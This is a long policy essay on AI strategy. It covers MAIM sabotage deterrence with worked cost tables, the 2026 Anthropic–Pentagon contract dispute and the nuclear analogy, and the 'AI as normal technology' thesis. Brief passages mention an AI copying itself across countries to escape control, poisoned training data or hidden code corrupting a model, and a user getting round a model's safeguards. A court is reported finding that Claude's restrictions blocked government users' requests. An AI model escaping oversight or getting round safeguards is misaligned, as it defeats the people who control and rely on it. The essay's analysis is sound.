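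In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Spying to prevent such surprises can make tensions worse, because an agent who can report on a rival's work can also steal it.

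Events in 2026 support Arnold's concern about speed. The public learned only in November that OpenAI's pretraining progress had sped up early in the year. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but they would still have had to work out how this affected the balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

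A blackout, however, is obvious once it happens, while companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival never has a clear moment to strike. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the draft treaty on computing clusters, also argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win states the right to inspect each other's projects. MIRI objects that the threat isn't credible until states have those inspections, because without them they can't detect what they are threatening to respond to.

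### When sabotage is worth its cost

Suppose a rival's project has a 30% chance of causing a state a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 30. Sabotaging the project carries an expected loss of 20, mostly from the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. At a 50% success rate it prevents an expected loss of 15, which is less than 20, while at 80% it prevents 24.

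Bad intelligence can lead a state to choose sabotage when the risk outweighs the benefit. If the true chance of the loss is 20% rather than 30%, sabotage with an 80% success rate reduces the expected loss by only 16, while the sabotage itself carries an expected loss of 20.

Copying the model weights also lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds. Suppose a saboteur has an 80% chance of stopping a project at a single site. If the rival keeps a copy of the weights at a second site with enough compute to continue, the saboteur has to disable both sites. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance of stopping the project is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

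| Sites able to continue the project | Chance of stopping all of them | Expected loss prevented | Gain after a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 19.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 51% | 15.4 | −4.6 |

A single spare site is enough to make sabotage not worthwhile. In practice it would be even less worthwhile, since attacking three sites takes more resources than attacking one. In nuclear deterrence, the few weapons that survive an attack make the threat of retaliation believable, whereas in MAIM the surviving sites weaken the threat of sabotage because they belong to the project under attack.

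Storing a copy of the weights is cheap, but using it to continue a training run requires a second site with its own chips and electricity. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to the problem of copying, because the data centres that train leading models cost billions of dollars and produce too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Mazarr thinks stopping a rival would be a much larger task, because he counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, more than either could hit without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would be closer to right than Mazarr if a bid for superintelligence needed a few giant data centres, but not if developers learned to spread the work across many ordinary ones.

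Sabotage may also do less damage than planned. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. Chips spread across different buildings, makes and operators would be harder to destroy with a single attack. If someone tampers with a training run, the developer can restore the last good version.

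Backups are a poor defence against damage that nobody notices. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had. Any backup made after the tampering would contain the same code. The developer could return to a clean version only if it knew when the tampering began, and the US government might hesitate to use the model for military planning.

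### Delaying a rival and deterring one

MIRI describes war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, even when it included missile strikes. The sample is small, and the players were guessing at what real attacks could do.

A state that only wants to keep up may just need to delay its rival. If it is six months behind, a six-month delay closes the gap. Stealing the rival's weights could have a similar effect, as Wildeford and Delaney note, although a thief with fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage. Because weights can be copied, a lead is harder to destroy by sabotage but easier to erase by theft, and a state that expects to catch up this way has less reason to attack.

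Even if sabotage is likely to succeed, it deters a rival only if the rival decides not to start. Suppose the rival's project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it survives. At the 80% success rate that made sabotage worthwhile, the project still has an expected value of 20, twice its cost, so the rival goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project worth less than it costs. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

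Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. Defending a project against sabotage takes money and time away from research, and a rival that refuses to negotiate while it strengthens its defences reveals its intentions. Threats against particular methods, such as fully automated research, might also push the rival towards safer ones. These are reasons to expect a slower race, but deterring every state from entering one would require a harsher threat, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that such a threat, which would punish the country rather than spoil its project, is more likely to lead to war.

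### How sabotage could start a war

The expected cost of 20 in the example could stand for a 2% chance of a war with a cost of 1,000. If the rival doubled that chance by promising massive retaliation, the expected cost of sabotage would rise to 40. That is more than the whole expected loss of 30, so a state would hold back even if sabotage was certain to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative for the United States, which could protect its data centres and commit to severe retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

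Higher stakes make sabotage more attractive. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, perhaps because a government feared for its survival, sabotage at a cost of 20 would be worthwhile even with a 7% chance of success. Such a government might attack on very weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first. The 2025 RAND critique called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself causes this danger and that MAIM's warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. Governments could indeed panic without any doctrine of sabotage, but a published doctrine also encourages each side to prepare attacks and look for signs that it is time to launch them.

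*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Delaney accordingly lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as one policy that supporters of MAIM could back. This policy conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft, because criminals can exploit the same weaknesses as a foreign government's hackers.

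### Dominance and loss of control

MAIM best fits a threat model in which one state gains lasting power over the others. MAIM needs a small number of identifiable projects, a rival that notices when one pulls ahead, and enough time for that rival to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues also intend MAIM to prevent loss of control, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes fear of domination and fear of losing control as possible motives for sabotage. A state only a few weeks behind has little reason to fear domination, but still has reason to stop a careless rival from building an AI that nobody can control.

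The protection works only while the danger is in a known place. Once an AI system has copied itself to servers in many countries, bombing the laboratory that built it would achieve little. The scheme also gives a government no way to deal with recklessness in its own companies, except through pressure from abroad. And two states that keep pace with each other could both lose control of their AI systems without either seeking dominance.

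Sabotage might cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Modern War Institute essay warns that corrupted data could damage the features that keep an advanced AI system aligned with its owner's aims. Cutting a power cable carries less of this risk than poisoning training data, but poisoning is harder to trace and so may look safer to the saboteur.

### What strategists proposed in 2026

Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official views described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

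He proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI systems harder to disable, partly by hiding and dispersing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want those data centres to stay vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two other RAND researchers also favour resilience. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win or slow it.

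Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also removes a way to stop a project that really is dangerous. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment that lets one country dominate. His case is much weaker if the transition takes months, as Christiano thought possible by November 2026.

In December 2025, Delaney estimated MAIM's chance of working by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 70% probability that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he thought it 60% likely that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay US development by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but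 they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

In game theory, the predicted outcome of a rivalry depends on how long it lasts. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each country then prefers to sabotage, although both would be better off if both held back. In RAND's version, cooperation likewise produces the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

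*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in *Just Security*, argues that restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Repeated play is one way to reach that result. If each country gets 3 points per round when both show restraint, 1 when both sabotage, and 4 when it alone sabotages, ten rounds of mutual restraint bring each country 30 points. A country that sabotages once and then faces sabotage in return gets 4 + 9 × 1 = 13. But a country that expects to win permanently in the next round has no later rounds to worry about, so restraint is hardest to maintain when one side thinks it is about to build superintelligence.

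## The nuclear comparison in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that sees AI as a source of military power has to decide how much control it wants over the companies that build it. The US government faced this question in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. Shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for export controls by comparing selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Within weeks, a critic used the same comparison to argue that no government would let a company like Amodei's set terms for its military.

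### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei (2026) explained both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He considered domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democracy, even where the law still allowed it. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them.

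In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the label implies Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply it is essential.

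The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that would have applied to the cloud companies that run its models. The formal letter was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

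### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis to think Anthropic would sabotage its model. Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

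On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation that Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation under way overseas. Unlike Lin, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions.

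On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, when Congress's own statements suggest that it wrote the law for other threats. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in effect in the meantime.

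The nuclear comparison mattered more in the public debate than in court, where the government mostly argued about trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", and that Anthropic's lawyer answered that an agency that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it. Government lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. These arguments would apply to any software the military depends on and can't inspect, whether or not it was as powerful as a nuclear weapon.

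### What Amodei was arguing for

Amodei told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The US government was then moving to allow the sales. The comparison supports export controls only if advanced chips give a hostile state dangerous power that the seller can't easily take back. The argument doesn't depend on whether the chips also have peaceful uses, or on whether a company or a government builds the AI.

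Amodei also mentions nuclear weapons in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. He worried that AI would give such people the expertise they lack, especially in biology. In both cases he was arguing about whom to keep away from a dangerous technology, which doesn't settle who should command it in a country that already has it.

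### Thompson's inference

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took up that second question in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay he published in his newsletter in early March. His argument runs as follows:

1. Laws work only if somebody has the power to enforce them. Nobody can enforce international law on the strongest states, so in practice power decides.
2. A few weapons change what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and is much harder to attack.
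3. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, the company that controls it could rival the US military.
4. No government would tolerate that. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson accepted that current models were nowhere near this powerful. He called the government's action extreme and said he did not want it to destroy Anthropic. In an interview on 2 March, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he presented the argument as a description of how governments behave, without endorsing what the Pentagon had done.

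He also advised Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass new surveillance laws, and said he would rather see elected leaders hold this power than Amodei. Someone could accept his prediction about governments but reject this advice, or agree that elected leaders should decide without believing that AI will rival an army.

Thompson also used the comparison to argue against the export controls Amodei favors. He argued that China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone while it needs chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If AI is equivalent to nuclear weapons and China can't have it, China would lose little by destroying TSMC's factories and would stop everyone else from getting ahead. Thompson would therefore let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best. This argument is closer to Amodei's original subject, since both concern rival states. The same comparison can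 support restricting exports or allowing them, depending on how the other side is likely to react.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn a similar conclusion before the dispute. In his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*, he called it insane to think that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine building atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise". He was concerned with who should develop the technology, while Thompson was concerned with who should decide how to use it. A government could leave development to companies and still insist on controlling military use, so someone could agree with Thompson without agreeing with Aschenbrenner.

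The economics writer Noah Smith supported Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state must have a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. He asked why anyone may use AI agents without a licence. In his example, an angry teenager gets round a model's safeguards and has it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. Smith suspects the main reason governments haven't regulated agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one for such an attack. US policy doesn't match the nuclear comparison, because a government that regarded leading AI models as nuclear weapons would be unlikely to let Anthropic's competitors sell them to the public.

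### Is AI more like industry than like a bomb?

Dwarkesh Patel agreed that the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he wrote that in its position he would probably have refused the deal too, because an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that can cut it off. As an example, he imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink satellite service from a war that Congress had not authorised. But Patel opposed the attempt to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms, and he gave two reasons why the nuclear comparison did not justify it.

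Patel's first objection was that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI has thousands of uses and is closer to industrialisation. He argued that Thompson's logic would have allowed governments to requisition any factory during the industrial revolution and destroy any manufacturer that refused. Industry also produced chemical weapons, bombers and eventually nuclear weapons, and free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses. Patel wants similar rules for AI, including rules on what governments may do with it.

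The history supports Patel less than he suggests. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars and had the factories make tanks and aircraft instead, and the Defense Production Act still lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. But when Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Governments have taken a great deal of control over industry in wartime, usually under legislation. That supports Patel's preference for legal limits, but not his picture of industry left mostly free.

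Rules about how AI is used also assume that somebody chooses the use and can be punished for it. They would work against an official who ordered illegal surveillance, but an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control could ignore them. Preventing such an escape would require rules about how developers build and test their models.

### Other suppliers

Patel's second reply was that the government could sign a voluntary contract with one of Anthropic's competitors instead of coercing Anthropic. Events have mostly supported him. OpenAI made its agreement within hours, and by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete.

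The Pentagon did depend on Anthropic for a while. Until the dispute, Claude was the only leading model available for its classified work. The department had 180 days to remove Claude, but it had not finished replacing it when that period ended on 2 September. Seven months is a long time during a war, but much less than the government would need to replace the only company that could make nuclear weapons. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also says that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly.

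Patel would change his mind if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked impossible to close. He agrees that in that case the organisation should not be a private company. He and Thompson therefore disagree more about how many companies will have the most powerful AI than about what governments should tolerate.

### Prediction, motive and democracy

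In March, Wiblin objected that Thompson moves from predicting that powerful governments will crush a company to suggesting that people should accept it. He also questioned the government's motive. A government that had just concluded that companies were building private nuclear weapons would, he argued, act against the whole industry, ask Congress for new laws and worry about designs leaking to China. The Trump administration instead punished one company and offered its rivals looser terms. According to Wiblin, it even accepted from OpenAI the same contract termination conditions that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

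This is good evidence that fear of a private superpower did not drive the decision. It doesn't refute Thompson's prediction about what a government would do if that fear became real. But he presented only two outcomes, submission or destruction, and with current AI the government could also buy elsewhere. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business, and in August it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

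Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, based his criticism on democracy instead. He wants elected leaders, rather than executives, to decide what counts as an "autonomous" or a "defensive" weapon. His argument doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons, because it would apply equally to a company that sold the army radios and kept a say in how soldiers used them. The journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's essay a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, read it as a case against rule by corporations.

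Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, accepted much of this. In a passage Smith quotes, Ball wrote that the military probably shouldn't agree to policy limits set by suppliers, but that it should have cancelled the contract in response. He thought punishing Anthropic threatened the principle of private property. Wiblin added that democratic states let people decline work they object to. He also cited a YouGov poll for The Economist in which nearly twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to restrict military use as wanted the military to decide freely. The poll shows that the limits were popular, but it doesn't establish who has the authority to impose them.

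### Which links carry over

Thompson's argument depends on the threat of a private company becoming powerful enough to defy the state.

| What the argument needs | Private nuclear weapons | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner could coerce a state | Yes | Not yet, as Thompson accepts |
| The state can't obtain the technology elsewhere | Yes, if only one company makes them | No, several companies compete |
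| The state can take over without disrupting much else | Yes, because a bomb has one use | No, because businesses and the public use the same models |
| The state can then keep others from having it | Fairly easy while it controls the plutonium and uranium | Possible with large numbers of chips, difficult with copied weights |

Destructive power is the feature most likely to carry over as models improve. If one company also gained a long lead, most of the table's last column would change and Thompson's prediction would become much more plausible. The models would still have many uses, so a government that seized the company would take over a service that much of the economy relied on.

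Thompson acknowledged the problem of copied weights in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises. He also noted that the government paid for the Manhattan Project from the start, whereas AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year that they can recover only by selling to everyone. Private companies still did much of the work in the nuclear programme. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford and ran them until it left in 1946, when the government replaced it with General Electric. DuPont never tried to decide how the army used the bomb, so its case is relevant only to whether a supplier may withdraw.

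The nuclear comparison fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Governments have adopted something like the autonomous weapons limit for nuclear arms. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The surveillance limit has no real nuclear counterpart, because nuclear weapons can't be used to read citizens' messages. People who think of AI as a nuclear weapon naturally want the state to hold it, and may overlook the danger that a state could use AI against its own citizens.

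### Nuclear power stations and banks

Anthropic has chosen milder comparisons for its own oversight. In a passage from its safety roadmap that Patel quotes, it wrote that the most advanced AI might need governance "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to today's rules for software. In the United States, private companies own nuclear power stations and run them under licence. A regulator can shut down an unsafe reactor, but the army has no special claim on the electricity.

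Anthropic's comparison with nuclear energy supports having a regulator that requires more safeguards, while the Pentagon was demanding that the company remove some. This difference helps answer a charge of hypocrisy from the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that someone can let a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when he closes them to collect bribes.

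Patel thinks even this kind of regulation is dangerous. He argues that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could apply them to a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help with surveillance. The dispute supports his argument, since officials had used a law associated with foreign suppliers such as China's Huawei against an American company. AI regulators also have no measure as precise as the radiation readings available to nuclear regulators. Patel accepts that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but he admits that he doesn't know how to design it so that governments can't abuse it.

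In an October 2026 post titled *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluation group METR had access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports.

A resident examiner can follow a bank's decisions as its staff make them, instead of relying on what the bank later chooses to disclose. METR's staff have a similar advantage, which is useful if a company overlooks or hides dangerous behaviour by its models. But they lack an examiner's legal powers. A US bank can't send its examiners away, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. METR has more freedom to publish, because bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. The record of bank supervision is also a reason for caution,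 since examiners were already working inside the largest US banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

The comparison with bank examiners depends on far fewer similarities than Thompson's does. It requires only that a company has important records that outsiders can't see, and that inspectors can understand them. But it also covers much less of the dispute with the Pentagon. METR's staff could check how Anthropic trains and tests Claude, but would have no authority over an agency that used Claude for surveillance on a classified network.

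## AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity

METR's evaluators can watch Anthropic build a model, but much of a technology's effect on society depends on how people use it after its release. Dwarkesh Patel relied on this point when he compared AI with industrialisation and called for laws on its uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

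In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that society has no time to respond.

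People who see AI as an ordinary technology distinguish three stages in its development and use. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an editor that writes computer code. Adoption begins when people and companies decide to use the products and continues as they change the way they work. Companies can release better models every few months, but hospitals, courts and banks adopt them only as fast as their own procedures allow.

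Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. One of the essay's examples is a tool that Epic, a software company, sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Hospitals that have had this experience will test the next tool for longer, no matter how good its model is.

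### How factories switched to electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and factories began to install electric motors later that decade. But productivity in American manufacturing did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had raised productivity so little.

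In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners built workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short and placed machines according to how much power each needed. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use. When owners switched to electricity, many at first replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed the work little.

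The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off any that were idle. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 55% in 1919. Owners had good reasons to wait, because their old buildings and engines still worked and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these smaller motors.

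A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old approvals and meetings is much like the owner who kept the shafts. Software companies already show the effect. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, review it and persuade customers to install it.

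The history of electricity is weaker evidence about how long the delay will last. An AI agent can use the same computers, documents and email as the staff, so an organisation doesn't need a new building to use one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also observes that each wave of computing, from personal computers to mobile phones, spread faster than the one before. Reorganising work around AI may therefore take less than the forty years it took with electricity.

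### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

If AI spreads slowly through institutions, governments have time to respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise against non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies through licences, secrecy or bans on publishing model weights. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents no matter who has the technology.

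They object that non-proliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to train a model spreads and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it concentrates power in a few companies, and that if most of the economy relies on those companies' models, a single flaw can affect everyone. Finally, they argue that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email could have the same text whether it is meant for advertising or fraud. An email provider that scans for malicious links is better placed to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message.

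Resilience in this sense includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better software security and stricter checks on laboratories that sell genetic material. Much of this would be useful even without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm, for instance by making inequality worse, if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

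Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument counts against ambitious safety legislation, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not against laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. People who cite the phrase "normal technology" to oppose all regulation therefore contradict the argument it comes from.

### What electricity could not do

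Advanced AI differs from electric motors in three ways, each of which affects a separate part of the theory. Electric motors could not design better motors or copy themselves, and people had to do all the work of rebuilding factories around them.

Once AI can do AI research, progress at the invention stage depends less on how many researchers a company can hire. The ability to copy AI affects the innovation stage, because a company that has trained one good bookkeeping agent can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has the chips.

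The third difference is that AI can speed up its own adoption. An agent can connect a hospital's old databases, rewrite its software, prepare the documents for a safety review and teach the staff to use the result. That would remove much of the delay that factories experienced with electricity. Some delay would remain, because an agent cannot grant itself a licence, accept legal liability or make patients trust it. Adoption would then depend mostly on the decisions that people reserve for themselves, and the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would make those decisions harder to keep in human hands.

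*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects mainly to the word "normal". Earlier machines left most mental work to people, and the post argues that the word doesn't fit if AI systems can eventually replace people in much of what they do, even over several decades. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't challenge the forecast about speed. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay may be popular because people would like it to be true. Like Chiang's talk of projection, this doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

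*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the assumptions behind slow forecasts, asks the more useful question of whether developers can create very advanced AI without leaving the laboratory. If AI has to learn from real hospitals and businesses, slow adoption will also slow invention. If it can learn enough from laboratory tests, a company could have an extremely capable system while most of the economy still uses older ones.

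### What Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan said in November 2026

The theory had changed somewhat by 10 November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

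Kapoor and his colleagues chart views of AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the development of models. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules. Kapoor and his colleagues take both seriously, which leads them to ask how institutions should change.

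Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls only to 7.3 years. Kapoor and colleagues go further than sceptics often do by asking whether the trials could be faster too. If reforms also halved that stage, the drug would take 3.8 years, and most of the time saved would come from changing the institution. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the slow steps have to follow one another.

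They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, which is much the same as the "intelligence recursion" that MAIM is meant to deter. They want to measure it to get early warning, but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They think there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

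This concession is larger than it looks, because a theory in which people set the pace needs people to be essential at every stage, and Kapoor and his colleagues now treat that as something to test at the first stage. The policy could still hold if the test shows that people aren't essential there. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, and that this would be true even if AI improved itself.

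### Slow adoption in the economy

Adoption figures mostly support the comparison with electricity. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

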